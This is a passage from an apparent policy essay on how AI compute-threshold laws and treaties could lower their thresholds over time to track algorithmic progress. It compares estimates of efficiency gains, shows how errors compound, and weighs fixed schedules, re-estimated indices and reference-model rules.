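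The same problem can affect a single threshold as it falls. Suppose each year's new methods cut the compute needed threefold for a run of 10^26 FLOP but only twofold for a run of 10^24, and the gain keeps shrinking at the same pace for smaller runs. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^24 after five years. A threshold divided by 3 every year would by then be about 4 × 10^23, which is 2.4 times too low. After ten years it would be 32 times too low, and the law would cover many small developers whose models were much less capable than the ones it was written for.

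The error could also go the other way. Filtering seems to help small runs more than large ones, and the techniques the Chicago group combined worked best in its smaller model. If gains like these outweighed those from better designs, a threshold would have to fall faster as it got lower. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger, because none varied designs, data and post-training together at several scales.

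Regulators could measure algorithmic progress close to the threshold they want to adjust, which is much easier when the threshold is low. At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, one run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, so a public body could afford to train old and new designs many times. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, so regulators would probably have to rely on data from companies or extrapolate from smaller runs.

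## Which estimate should set the size of the cut?

A law that lowers its threshold by rule must use a single value of g, and within a few years the choice of estimate can matter more than the starting threshold. The table shows where a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would stand after three annual cuts, and how much the chips for a run of that size would cost at Heim and Koessler's prices.

| Threshold divided each year by | Origin of the rate | Threshold after three cuts | Chip cost of a run at the threshold |
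|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Forum suggestion of a yearly halving | 1.3 × 10^25 | $9 million |
| 3 | Study of 231 language models | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 | $70,000 |
| 16 | MIRI's median | 2.4 × 10^22 | $17,000 |
| 60 | MIRI's weighted mean, rounded | 4.6 × 10^20 | $320 |

At a rate of 2, the law would still apply only to developers who can spend millions of dollars on a training run, but at 60 it would apply to anyone who can spend a few hundred. The thresholds in the last two rows are below 10^23 FLOP, the level above which a model normally counts as general-purpose according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Using an official estimate would not settle the threshold either, because the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leads to thresholds from 1.3 × 10^25 down to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a 27-fold difference.

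### Five tests for an estimate

None of the laws and treaty drafts has criteria for choosing between estimates. The five tests below are a suggestion, based on weaknesses that researchers have found in their own and each other's work:

1. Does the estimate measure catch-up or frontier progress, and which does the law need?
2. Does it cover the same stages of training that the law counts as compute?
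3. Does it hold for training runs near the size of the threshold?
4. Is it recent?
5. Can an outsider reproduce it?

A law meant to keep covering an existing capability should use an estimate of catch-up progress, while a ban on capabilities that nobody has reached should use an estimate of frontier progress. Frontier progress is harder to measure because, as Aaron Scher of MIRI points out, it depends on what would have happened if somebody had run older methods with far more compute.

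The second test is difficult for every published estimate. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Scher's compute figures generally leave out post-training, although the test scores include its benefits. Suppose an old model took 10^25 FLOP, and a new one matches it with 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and another 10^24 of reinforcement learning. An index built on Scher's data would show a tenfold fall, but the compute counted under SB 53 would have fallen only fivefold. Scher believes post-training adds less than 10% to the compute of the vast majority of models in the data, so the error should be small for those, but not for models such as Grok 4 that used much more.

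Estimates from pre-training alone are too low, because they miss capabilities that post-training adds with little compute. The main estimate that Anson Ho of Epoch AI knows of for post-training is threefold progress a year, which Anthropic gave informally and without stating its reasoning. Multiplying it by the threefold estimate for pre-training gives ninefold, close to Ho's overall guess of tenfold, but that is weak evidence. MIRI's draft treaty would need two rates, because it has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

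An estimate that is easy to reproduce can come from training runs much smaller than those a threshold is meant to cover. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete publicly to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used the contest's records to estimate that the compute needed for models like GPT-2 fell 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Every record comes with the model's design and training curves, so outsiders can check the result. But the contestants all use the same data, so the estimate leaves out gains from better data. A rough allowance for those gains raises it to 2.2-fold a year. The runs are also about a hundred-millionth the size of a 10^26 FLOP run, and some of the contestants' techniques probably don't work in larger models.

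Recent data matter because the older studies mostly predate reasoning models, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up since. But recent periods are short. Starting Scher's analysis in July 2024 instead of March 2023 left the median almost unchanged at about 17 but raised the weighted mean to about 70.

Scher also published the data and code, and the history of that analysis shows why the fifth test matters. An early version gave a rate of about 200, partly because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for two models. The method keeps only the model that used the least compute at each score, so one figure that is far too low can set the whole trend. The median also depends on the choice of data, rising from 16 to 70 when models with less certain compute figures are included and falling to 13 when only those with the most certain figures are used.

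The forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* has only one usable comparison, between Chinchilla and Qwen-14B, which came out 18 months apart. The two models scored similarly on MMLU, but Chinchilla took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Qwen-14B took 2.5 × 10^23. That works out to a 1.7-fold reduction in training compute per year. The estimate is easy to check, but a law should not depend on one pair of models.

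No estimate passes all five tests. Scher's median of 16 comes closest for a law about existing capabilities, though it needs a correction for post-training compute. Ho's figure of 10 is meant to cover all training, but it is a personal judgment that others can't reproduce.

### What unequal costs do to the choice

With this much uncertainty, the choice also depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose that a cut that is too large does nine times as much harm as one that is too small by the same factor. The best rate is then the one that the true g has a 10% chance of falling below. At that rate, the true g is nine times as likely to be higher as lower, so the expected harm from raising the rate slightly equals the expected benefit.

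This is a standard result in decision theory, and it works with any estimate with a range of uncertainty. Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 presumably leaves a 10% chance on each side, so the best rate in this example is 2. If cuts that are too small do nine times as much harm as cuts that are too large, the best rate is 50. The figures for a threefold difference assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

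| Which mistake does more harm | Best annual rate, given Ho's range |
|---|---|
| Too large a cut, nine times as much | 2 |
| Too large a cut, three times as much | 4 |
| Both equally harmful | 10 |
| Too small a cut, three times as much | 23 |
| Too small a cut, nine times as much | 50 |

Ho did not use the interval in this way, and the calculation assumes that harm grows steadily with the size of the error, measured in factors of ten, which would not be true of a catastrophe. The table still shows that two people who agree completely about the evidence could reasonably choose rates that differ by a factor of 25.

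### Why a reporting law favours smaller cuts

California's legislature wanted SB 53 to cover the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the law's opening findings. Suppose the true g is 3 but the state divides its threshold by 10 every year. After three years the threshold would be 10^23 FLOP, 37 times too low. Developers whose runs cost between about $70,000 and $2.6 million would have to comply, even though their models lack the capabilities the law was written for.

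In the EU the consequences would be more serious. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models and their hardware. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Two tenfold cuts would lower the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^23, the usual minimum for a general-purpose model. Nearly every general-purpose model would then face the duties the Act reserves for the most advanced ones.

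Too small a cut does less damage under a reporting law. Some developers don't report, but their models would have been legal anyway, and the legislature can lower the threshold when it notices the problem. California's legislature accepted this risk openly in the findings of SB 53, where it recognised that models behind the frontier may become catastrophically dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed" if they do. SB 53 sets no rate for lowering its threshold, so the case for a low rate is an inference from these consequences.

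The best reply is that a regulator whose reporting threshold is too high never hears about the models that would reveal the mistake, while one whose threshold is too low receives many dull reports and learns that it can safely raise the threshold. The burden on small firms can also be light. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must also avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

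This reply is persuasive for a simple duty to notify, where a rate of 10 might be acceptable, but weaker for duties as heavy as the EU's, where a rate between 2 and 4 seems more reasonable. If the EU's threshold is too low, a provider above it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the extra duties end if the European Commission agrees. But each appeal covers only one model, and a small firm would have to pay for its own.

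### Why a ban favours larger cuts

Under a ban, too small a cut could allow someone to train a model that the ban is meant to prevent. Barnett explains that governments might be unable to undo this because developers keep many copies of a model during training, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte of storage. One country could delete every copy and still have no way to prove it to another. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so governments would have to monitor small groups of chips that they could previously ignore.

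Barnett considers developing such a model almost impossible to reverse, and includes in this category models that could help build more dangerous successors. Nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early. MIRI's explanation of its draft treaty compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. MIRI acknowledges that setting the threshold too low would waste a great deal of value, but considers setting it too high very dangerous. Neither Barnett nor MIRI concludes that the threshold should fall by a particular factor each year. But if missing a dangerous model is at least nine times as bad as banning a harmless one, the calculation above gives a factor of 50 or more.

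The strongest objection to such a rate is that it would soon make the ban unenforceable. Starting from MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would fall to 2 × 10^22 after one year and 4 × 10^20 after two. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips, the largest group its treaty would leave unmonitored, need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the second-year limit in about seven hours. MIRI chose to begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross that level by accident, but after two years the ban itself would apply far below it. The ban might also lose the support it needs, because it would stop useful research.

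The first test also counts against the highest rates, because Scher's estimates of 16 and 60 are for catch-up progress. If the treaty's restrictions on research worked, progress would slow further.

These objections justify a rate below 50, but not one as low as 2 or 3. The threefold estimate leaves out most of the gains from post-training, and research restrictions would take time to work. A rate of about 10 is a reasonable compromise for the first years of a ban, with a lower starting threshold for extra caution. MIRI already sets its limit below the compute of today's leading models. A starting threshold ten times lower protects against an underestimate of g without forcing ever larger cuts afterwards.

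### Central, pooled or deliberately low

A central estimate such as 10 is the simplest choice, and the right one if both mistakes are equally harmful. But the central estimate keeps changing. Anyone who relied on the 2024 study would have used 3, and two years later one of its authors preferred 10.

Pooling several estimates keeps any single study from deciding the result, but the result still depends on which studies are chosen and how they are weighted. Tadepalli's pooled rate of about 2.5 would bring a threshold of 10^26 FLOP down to roughly 6 × 10^24 after three cuts. Averaging works best when studies measure the same thing with different errors, but the four studies Tadepalli pools measure different things.

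Even the unit matters. Take two estimates of g, 3 and 60, and give them equal weight:

- averaging the factors themselves gives 31.5;
- averaging their logarithms, as Tadepalli does, gives 13.4;
- averaging their halving times gives 5.7.

After three cuts, the thresholds range from about 3 × 10^21 to more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP, although they are calculated from the same two numbers. A law that used a pooled estimate would have to specify the averaging method as well as the studies.

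The third option is to choose a rate that is probably too low, such as 2, and accept that the law will miss some models. Small developers get years of warning, and a regulator can speed up the cuts later. For a reporting law with heavy duties, this may well be the best choice.

But a low rate only slows the loss of coverage. If the true g is 10, a threshold that halves every year is 125 times too high after three years, compared with 1,000 times if it had never been cut. If the threshold began at 10^26 FLOP, a developer just under it could then train a model that would have taken more than 10^28 FLOP at the start. Since 2 is the bottom of Ho's 80% interval, Ho's estimate implies a roughly 90% chance that halving the threshold every year is too slow.

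## How do errors build up over successive cuts?

An error in g compounds with every cut, because each cut starts from the threshold the previous one set. If a law divides its threshold by 3 every year and the true g is 10, the threshold is about 3 times too high after one year, 37 times after three years and 410 times after five. Rebasing, which means resetting the threshold from a direct estimate of its proper level, stops this growth. Most other safeguards only slow it or replace one kind of error with another.

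### How a wrong rate compounds

The basic rule sets the threshold after n years at T(0) / g^n. Nobody knows g exactly, so a law has to use an estimate, written ĝ. The threshold is then wrong by a factor of:

(T(0) / ĝ^n) ÷ (T(0) / g^n) = (g / ĝ)^n

A result above 1 means the threshold is too high. If the estimate is 3 but the true g is 10, a threshold that began at 10^26 FLOP would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after five cuts, although developers would need only 10^21 FLOP to reach the original capability. The opposite mistake, using 10 when the true g is 3, makes the threshold too low by the same factors.

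Smaller mistakes take longer to matter. Suppose legislators choose a rate of 3 and can accept a threshold up to ten times too high. The threshold would stay within that limit for eight years if the true g is 4, for a little over three years if it is 6, and for less than two if it is 10.

The starting threshold, T(0), cancels out of the formula, so starting lower doesn't change how fast the error grows. It does provide a margin, because every later threshold is lower too.

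Taking logarithms turns the factor into n × (ln g − ln ĝ), so on a logarithmic scale a steady bias grows in proportion to the number of years. Progress also varies from year to year, which adds a second source of error. If e1, e2 and so on are the amounts by which each year's progress departs from the average, again in logarithms, then:

ln(error) = n × (ln g − ln ĝ) + (e1 + e2 + … + en)

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derive the same equation for forecasts of technology costs. If the yearly departures are independent, fast years partly cancel slow ones, and the sum over n years typically grows with √n instead of n, so it takes four times as many years to double.

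An index recalculated every year would reflect real changes of pace, but each new estimate would contain a measurement error. As before, the total error grows with n if the same mistake recurs every year, and with √n if each year's mistake is independent.

### Five years with a realistic range

The difference is large for an estimate as uncertain as Epoch AI's best guess of 10, which has an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. The top of the interval is 5 times the central value, and ln 5 is 1.61, so one standard deviation is 1.61 / 1.28, or 1.26. This is a factor of about 3.5 after one year.

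If the same error persists for five years, one standard deviation grows to 5 × 1.26, or about 6.3, a factor of 530. If the error is new and independent each year, one standard deviation grows to √5 × 1.26, or about 2.8, a factor of 17.

| Years of cuts | Typical error if it persists | Typical error if redrawn each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 43 | 9 |
| 5 | 530 | 17 |
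| 10 | 280,000 | 53 |

There is about one chance in three that the threshold is too high or too low by more than these factors. The larger figures assume that the law adopts a rate of 10 today and is never revised in light of new evidence, which is pessimistic. But even if only half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) persists and the other half is new each year, the typical error after five years is still about 130-fold.

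### Why most of the error is likely to persist

An index that uses the same method every year repeats that method's errors, so the main known flaws in the estimates will still be there next year. The bias that Whitfill identified will not average out, because laboratories will keep choosing their own compute budgets. Developers will probably still keep their post-training compute secret.

The choice of reference model has the same effect. In the example by Gundlach and colleagues, an index that used the old LSTM design as its reference would show progress of 63% a year. Over five years, that rate would cut the threshold more than elevenfold for developers whose methods had not improved.

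Some errors average out. For example, a strong model trained with little compute may happen to come out in December instead of January, or a database may list the wrong compute figure for one model. More years of data reduce errors like these, but they don't reduce a bias in the method.

Even without any bias, a short record leaves the average rate uncertain. Farmer and Lafond show that if forecasters estimate a trend from m years of data, the error in the trend outweighs the accumulated yearly shocks once they look more than m years ahead. The recent estimates of g mostly rest on models from 2023 to 2025, so the persistent error in the trend would be the larger problem after about three years.

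Farmer and Lafond also tested their equations on the costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer hardware. Starting from past dates, they forecast later costs using the previous few years of data and compared the forecasts with what happened. The squared errors were about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce. The results fit much better if a fast year tends to be followed by another, so even the √n rule underestimates the errors.

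Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the data. Its cost fell about 2.3-fold a year, and progress in a typical year missed that trend by about the same factor. If this relationship held at a g of 3, progress in a single year would typically miss the trend by a factor of 2.4. A fixed schedule would then be off by a factor of about 7 after five years, even if legislators had the average rate right. That figure is only a rough guide, since no technology in the data improved as fast as AI training.

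### What price statisticians know about drift

Statisticians who measure inflation face a related problem. They can compare this month's prices directly with those of a base month, or they can multiply a series of month-to-month changes to get a chained index. In principle, the two methods should agree. Likewise, if algorithmic progress is threefold from 2026 to 2027 and fourfold from 2027 to 2028, a direct comparison of 2026 with 2028 should show twelvefold progress. Statisticians call this requirement the circularity test, and chained indices often fail it.

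The gap can be large. In *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) studied household purchases in 178 product categories over eight years. A chained monthly index showed prices falling by 16%, while an index that compared every month with all the others showed a rise of 2.5%. Diewert (2021) also warns in *Chain drift problem and multilateral indices* that chaining volatile data can produce trends "too large to be credible".

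Drift can arise from the arithmetic alone. *"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Cage, Williams and Church, 2021) describes two goods whose prices alternate between $1 and $2, one rising whenever the other falls. Each period one price doubles and the other halves, so the average change is (2 + 1/2) / 2, or 1.25. The index therefore shows 25% inflation every period and roughly triples after five, although the prices only alternate between the same two values. Averaging the logarithms of the changes would give zero, which is another reason for a law to specify how its index combines estimates.

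Chaining does not always do this much harm. Cage and colleagues found that drift added only about 0.11% to the change in the main chained index of US consumer prices. The risk is greater when the items being compared keep changing. Fox and colleagues found that product turnover was the best predictor of drift, and by their final month only 32% of spending went on products that households had also bought in the first month.

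AI benchmarks are also replaced quickly. If the same test measured efficiency every year, most measurement errors would cancel, because an overestimate of the 2027 level would make progress look too fast before 2027 and too slow afterwards. But if the index switches to a new test in 2027, errors in that year's measurements no longer cancel and stay in every later threshold.

### Why rebasing stops the growth

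Rebasing removes the error accumulated from earlier cuts. Regulators measure how much compute developers now need for the capability that the law is meant to cover, and make that amount the new threshold. The new threshold starts with the error in that measurement, and further error builds up only over the years since the last rebasing.

If g is estimated at 3 but is really 10, accurate rebasing every two years would keep the threshold from ever being more than 11 times too high. Without rebasing, it would be 410 times too high by the fifth year and about 170,000 times too high by the tenth. In practice, the new measurements will not be exact. Suppose they are typically off by a factor of 3, and the law uses Epoch AI's central rate of 10 between rebasings, with an error that persists. The typical error just before each rebasing would then be about 16-fold, however long the law had been in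 force.

This error is still large, but it is stable. Annual rebasing would reduce it to about fivefold. The regulator would then measure the threshold directly and use g only to predict its fall over the coming year.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a mechanism to pause AI development, supports this use of capability tests. It argues that tests can't be the main trigger for a pause, because they can't reveal every risk, but are valuable for adjusting a compute threshold over time.

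#### A test that still works years later

Rebasing needs a test whose scores mean the same thing in 2031 as in 2026. A test can still serve this purpose after the leading models all get nearly full marks and it can no longer rank them, because regulators only need to know how much compute a new model needs to match an old score. If the reference model scored 50%, the test can separate small models that reach 50% from those that don't, even after every leading model scores 99%.

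Other problems are harder to avoid. If questions leak or developers train models for the test, a small model could reach the old score without the old capability. The regulator can keep its questions secret, but each test of a developer's model may expose them. A 2031 model tested with better tools or much more time to reason may also match the reference model for reasons that have little to do with training.

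The test may also stop representing the danger. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that researchers can't easily translate scores into levels of risk. A law about biological weapons could end up with a threshold that closely tracks performance on general science questions but tracks the actual threat poorly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post by the evaluation organisation METR, says the most advanced capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

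If a single test can't stay useful, regulators could link several, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. This works only if enough models have scores on more than one of the tests. The team also suspects that its method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Fitting all the scores together avoids some of the drift that builds up when tests are linked one after another, but new results can change the estimates for past years. Price statisticians face the same trade-off, because splicing separate periods together avoids revisions but brings back some of the drift.

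### When the rate itself changes

All these calculations assume that g has a stable average. A sudden breakthrough and a lasting change in the pace of progress would cause different kinds of error in a threshold.

If a discovery made training seven times as efficient overnight and progress then continued at its previous rate, a fixed schedule would leave the threshold seven times too high. The error would persist, without compounding, until somebody corrected it.

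A change in the pace of progress does compound. If a year's efficiency gains start arriving in six months, g is squared, because the same factor applies twice in a year. A g of 3 becomes 9, and a g of 10 becomes 100. If the law kept dividing the threshold by 3 each year, the threshold would be 27 times too high after three years at the new pace.

AI-assisted research makes such a change plausible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that algorithmic progress is largely intellectual work, which AI may automate relatively early, and that developers can use a better training algorithm in their very next run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate measures growth in capabilities, not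 in training efficiency, so it does not mean that g has squared. It does make a constant rate look like a less safe assumption.

Regulators might detect a change in the pace of progress quickly, but not reliably. When Ho, Denain and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the growth of capabilities, their method usually detected it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. On real data, it found that capabilities had been growing 1.95 times as fast since about April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set out to detect. An alarm like this is a good reason to investigate, but if each one automatically led to larger cuts, the law would soon lower the threshold too far.

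Jumps in capability can also come from extra compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, speculates that the company trained it with about 10^27 FLOP but reports no reliable figures for recent models. If Anthropic used more compute than its usual trend predicts, the jump may be temporary. A regulator who believed that a 10^27 FLOP model had used only 10^26 would credit the missing factor of ten to better algorithms and might wrongly cut the threshold tenfold.

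A lagging index also leaves a lasting error. Suppose g rises from 3 to 9, but the cuts reflect this a year late. After that, the cuts are the right size, but the threshold stays three times too high because none of them makes up for the first year's cut, which was too small.

### Testing the safeguards

The table shows several safeguards applied to the same two mistakes. In one, the index gives 3 when the true g is 10. In the other, the index gives 10 when the true g is 3. The rebasing and correction rows generously assume that regulators find the right figure.

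| Safeguard | Error after five years: index 3, truth 10 | Error after five years: index 10, truth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 410 times too high | 410 times too low |
| Each cut limited to between 2 and 5 | 410 times too high | 13 times too low |
| Right rate after three years, past cuts kept | 37 times too high | 37 times too low |
| Right rate after three years, past cuts recalculated | None | None |
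| Schedule expires after three years, threshold frozen | 3,700 times too high | 4 times too low |
| Cuts by a lower bound of 2 | 3,100 times too high | 8 times too high |
| Rebasing every two years | 3 times too high | 3 times too low |

#### Limits on each change

A limit protects the threshold against an absurd estimate, such as the 30,000-fold yearly rate that Scher found for one benchmark score. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tested its price index for drift, it similarly capped monthly falls at 95% and monthly rises at 2,000%.

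But a limit of 5 has no effect when the index gives 3 and the true figure is 10. If the index correctly gives 10, the limit creates a steady bias of its own, which leaves the threshold 32 times too high after five years.

Carrying over the unused part of a cut would remove most of this bias. If the index called for a 20-fold cut and the limit was 5, the law would divide the threshold by 5 this year and save the remaining factor of 4 for later. Researchers could check the estimate before the rest of the cut was applied, and the regulator could cancel the rest if the estimate was wrong. If it was right, the threshold would catch up when progress slowed. But if the true rate stayed above the limit for years, the backlog would keep growing.

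#### Corrections in both directions

Changing the rate for future cuts leaves the error from past cuts in place. Suppose regulators divide a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 3 each year for three years, then learn that the true g is 10. Dividing by 10 in the fourth year lowers the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, but it should be 10^22. To remove the error, regulators have to calculate each threshold from the original starting point, using the latest estimate of all progress since then.

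That can cause large, sudden changes. In this example the threshold would fall 370-fold in a single year, and a firm planning a run of 10^23 FLOP would come under the law. With the opposite mistake, the threshold would rise twelvefold. Developers would welcome the rise, but some would already have paid for tests and paperwork that the corrected rule did not require.

Legislators might want to allow only downward corrections, especially under a ban. Random errors would then no longer cancel out. Suppose progress had stopped and a regulator measured the correct threshold once a year for five years, typically missing it by a factor of 3. A threshold that could only fall would end up at the lowest of the five results, typically about 3.5 times too low. The effect is smaller while g is high, because the correct threshold soon falls below the mistaken one.

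#### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits n, the number of years over which the error can compound. How much this helps depends on what happens when the date passes. If the cuts were too large and the threshold then freezes, the freeze helps because continuing progress lowers the correct level toward the threshold. A threshold that is 37 times too low would be about right again after 3.3 years if g is 3.

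If the cuts had been too small, freezing the threshold makes the error grow faster, by a factor of 10 a year instead of 3.3. Returning to the original threshold would be worse still. An expiry date is therefore useful mainly as a deadline for rebasing. If regulators miss the deadline, continuing the old cuts is safer for a ban than stopping them, but a reporting law with heavy duties might reasonably freeze its threshold.

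#### Cutting by a lower bound

Cutting by the bottom of an interval, such as 2, makes it unlikely that the threshold will fall too far, but if the true g is 10, the error grows fivefold annually. A law that does this has to specify whether the bound applies to each year's progress or to the total. Five yearly cuts at a lower bound of 2 reduce the threshold 32-fold. If the errors were independent, high and low years would partly cancel and the lower bound on total progress over five years would be about 2,700-fold, so the yearly cuts would lower the threshold far too little. If the same error recurs in full every year, the two calculations agree. A regulator who recalculates the bound for the whole period as evidence comes in does not have to guess which case applies.

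### Models that a correction cannot undo

Correcting a threshold does not undo the training it allowed. If a ban's threshold is 11 times too high just before rebasing, developers may already have lawfully trained models that the ban was meant to prevent. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof records of the training would not prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model, because someone could have extracted it by measuring physical signals from the chips.

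These errors matter less for a reporting law than for a ban, since regulators can extend reporting duties to existing models and ask developers to test them late. The designers of a ban have to prevent the error in the first place, so they should care about the largest error between rebasings rather than the average.

Suppose the starting threshold is correct, the law uses Epoch AI's rate of 10, and any error persists. To have a 90% chance that the threshold is not too high just before the next rebasing, the ban would have to start 5 times lower with annual rebasing, 25 times lower with rebasing every two years, and more than 3,000 times lower with rebasing every five. With a tenfold margin, the chance would be 97% after one year, 82% after two and 73% after three. Only frequent rebasing keeps the necessary margin small enough that a ban would not affect ordinary research.

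## Fixed halving, a re-estimated index or the cost of a reference model?

A law can lower its threshold in three main ways. A fixed schedule states every cut in advance. A re-estimated index sets each cut from the latest measurements of algorithmic progress. A reference-model rule sets the threshold at the compute it now takes to match a particular older model. The fixed schedule is the easiest to follow, but if progress speeds up, it can leave the threshold hundreds of times too high within five years. The other two can keep the threshold much closer to the right level, but they depend on measurements that small public tests easily distort. A fixed schedule that regulators regularly correct against a reference model is probably the best compromise.

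### A fixed schedule

Under fixed halving, the legislature chooses a base year and a starting threshold, and writes the resulting yearly thresholds into the law. If the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 and halved every January, it would be 5 × 10^25 in 2028 and about 3 × 10^24 in 2032. A company planning a data centre could look up which of its future training runs would be covered. The schedule would require no measurements, so disputes over them couldn't delay the cuts.

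The law would still have to specify which threshold applies to a training run that begins in December and ends in March. The simplest rule is to apply the threshold in force on the day training starts, although this gives developers a reason to start large runs just before the threshold drops.

The schedule's weakness is that evidence can't change it unless the legislature passes an amendment.

### A re-estimated index

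A re-estimated index takes more work each year:

1. Regulators start from a base year and a threshold, as before.
2. Every year, they collect test scores and training compute for new models.
3. They place old and new models on a common scale of capability.
4. They estimate how much less compute a model now needs to reach the same point on the scale.
5. They divide the threshold by that factor and publish the result.

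The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a working example of the third step. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. It measures capability rather than efficiency, so regulators would have to combine it with compute figures, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

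C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise once capability approaches the difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, new results can shift a model's score even if its own data have not changed, and the two fixed points "may be revisited". Scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a discussion at the index's launch, Epoch AI said it planned to let users recalculate the scores with their own selection of benchmarks, but a law would have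 to settle on one selection.

#### What happened when Epoch AI changed its method

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model. The new method starts with very broad assumptions about each AI model's capability and uses the benchmark results to narrow them to a range of probable values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models as the two reasons for the change.

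Stewart reports that earlier scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. The best score rose from 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026), or about 19 points a year. In the older data that Ho, Denain and colleagues used, a year of progress at the frontier was worth about 26 times as much training compute. If both figures hold, one point could change a compute threshold by a factor of roughly 1.2. An error of that size is minor compared with the disagreement over g, but some scores will have moved by more than the average.

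The new method could also help regulators decide whether a cheaper model matches an older one. Epoch AI now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A law could require, say, 90% confidence before a new model counts as a match.

Later that month, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the treatment of perfect scores. The new statistical model can't process a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9%. The formula suggests that, on ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% would put an AI model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would put it 22 points above. The AI model's other scores reduce the effect, but the choice between 99% and 99.9% can still affect the index. The problem becomes more common as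 AI models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

When the method changes, regulators could publish the old and new versions side by side for a year. This would show how much of the next threshold cut came from better algorithms and how much from the revision.

### The cost of a reference model

A reference-model rule needs neither a common scale nor an estimate of g. In the base year, legislators choose a model, record its scores on a set of tests and make its training compute the threshold. Every year after that, regulators look for the training run that matches those scores with the least compute, and that amount becomes the new threshold. SB 1047's similar-performance clause worked in much the same way, except that each developer had to make the comparison for itself.

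Regulators need rules on whether a new model counts as matching the reference model if it uses newer training data, learns from a stronger model's outputs or reasons for longer before it answers. Under a law about existing capabilities, all three should normally be allowed, but training on leaked test questions should not.

At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $23 million after a year if g is 3, and $7 million if g is 10. Most regulators couldn't afford that, so they would have to rely on models that companies had already released, and there might be none with the right score. A cheaper option is to track how quickly the cost of reproducing a much smaller old model falls, and assume that the cost for large models falls at the same pace. Several public projects track small models in this way, and their results show that the assumption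 is risky.

### Seven years of reproducing GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which took a week and cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a project called nanochat that measures how quickly eight H100 chips can train a model to match GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. In January 2026, this took 3.04 hours and cost about $73, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. The cost fell about 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

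*NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), a machine-written log, reports a faster record of 1.65 hours in June. At the same hourly price, that is about $40, which raises the yearly rate since 2019 to about 2.7.

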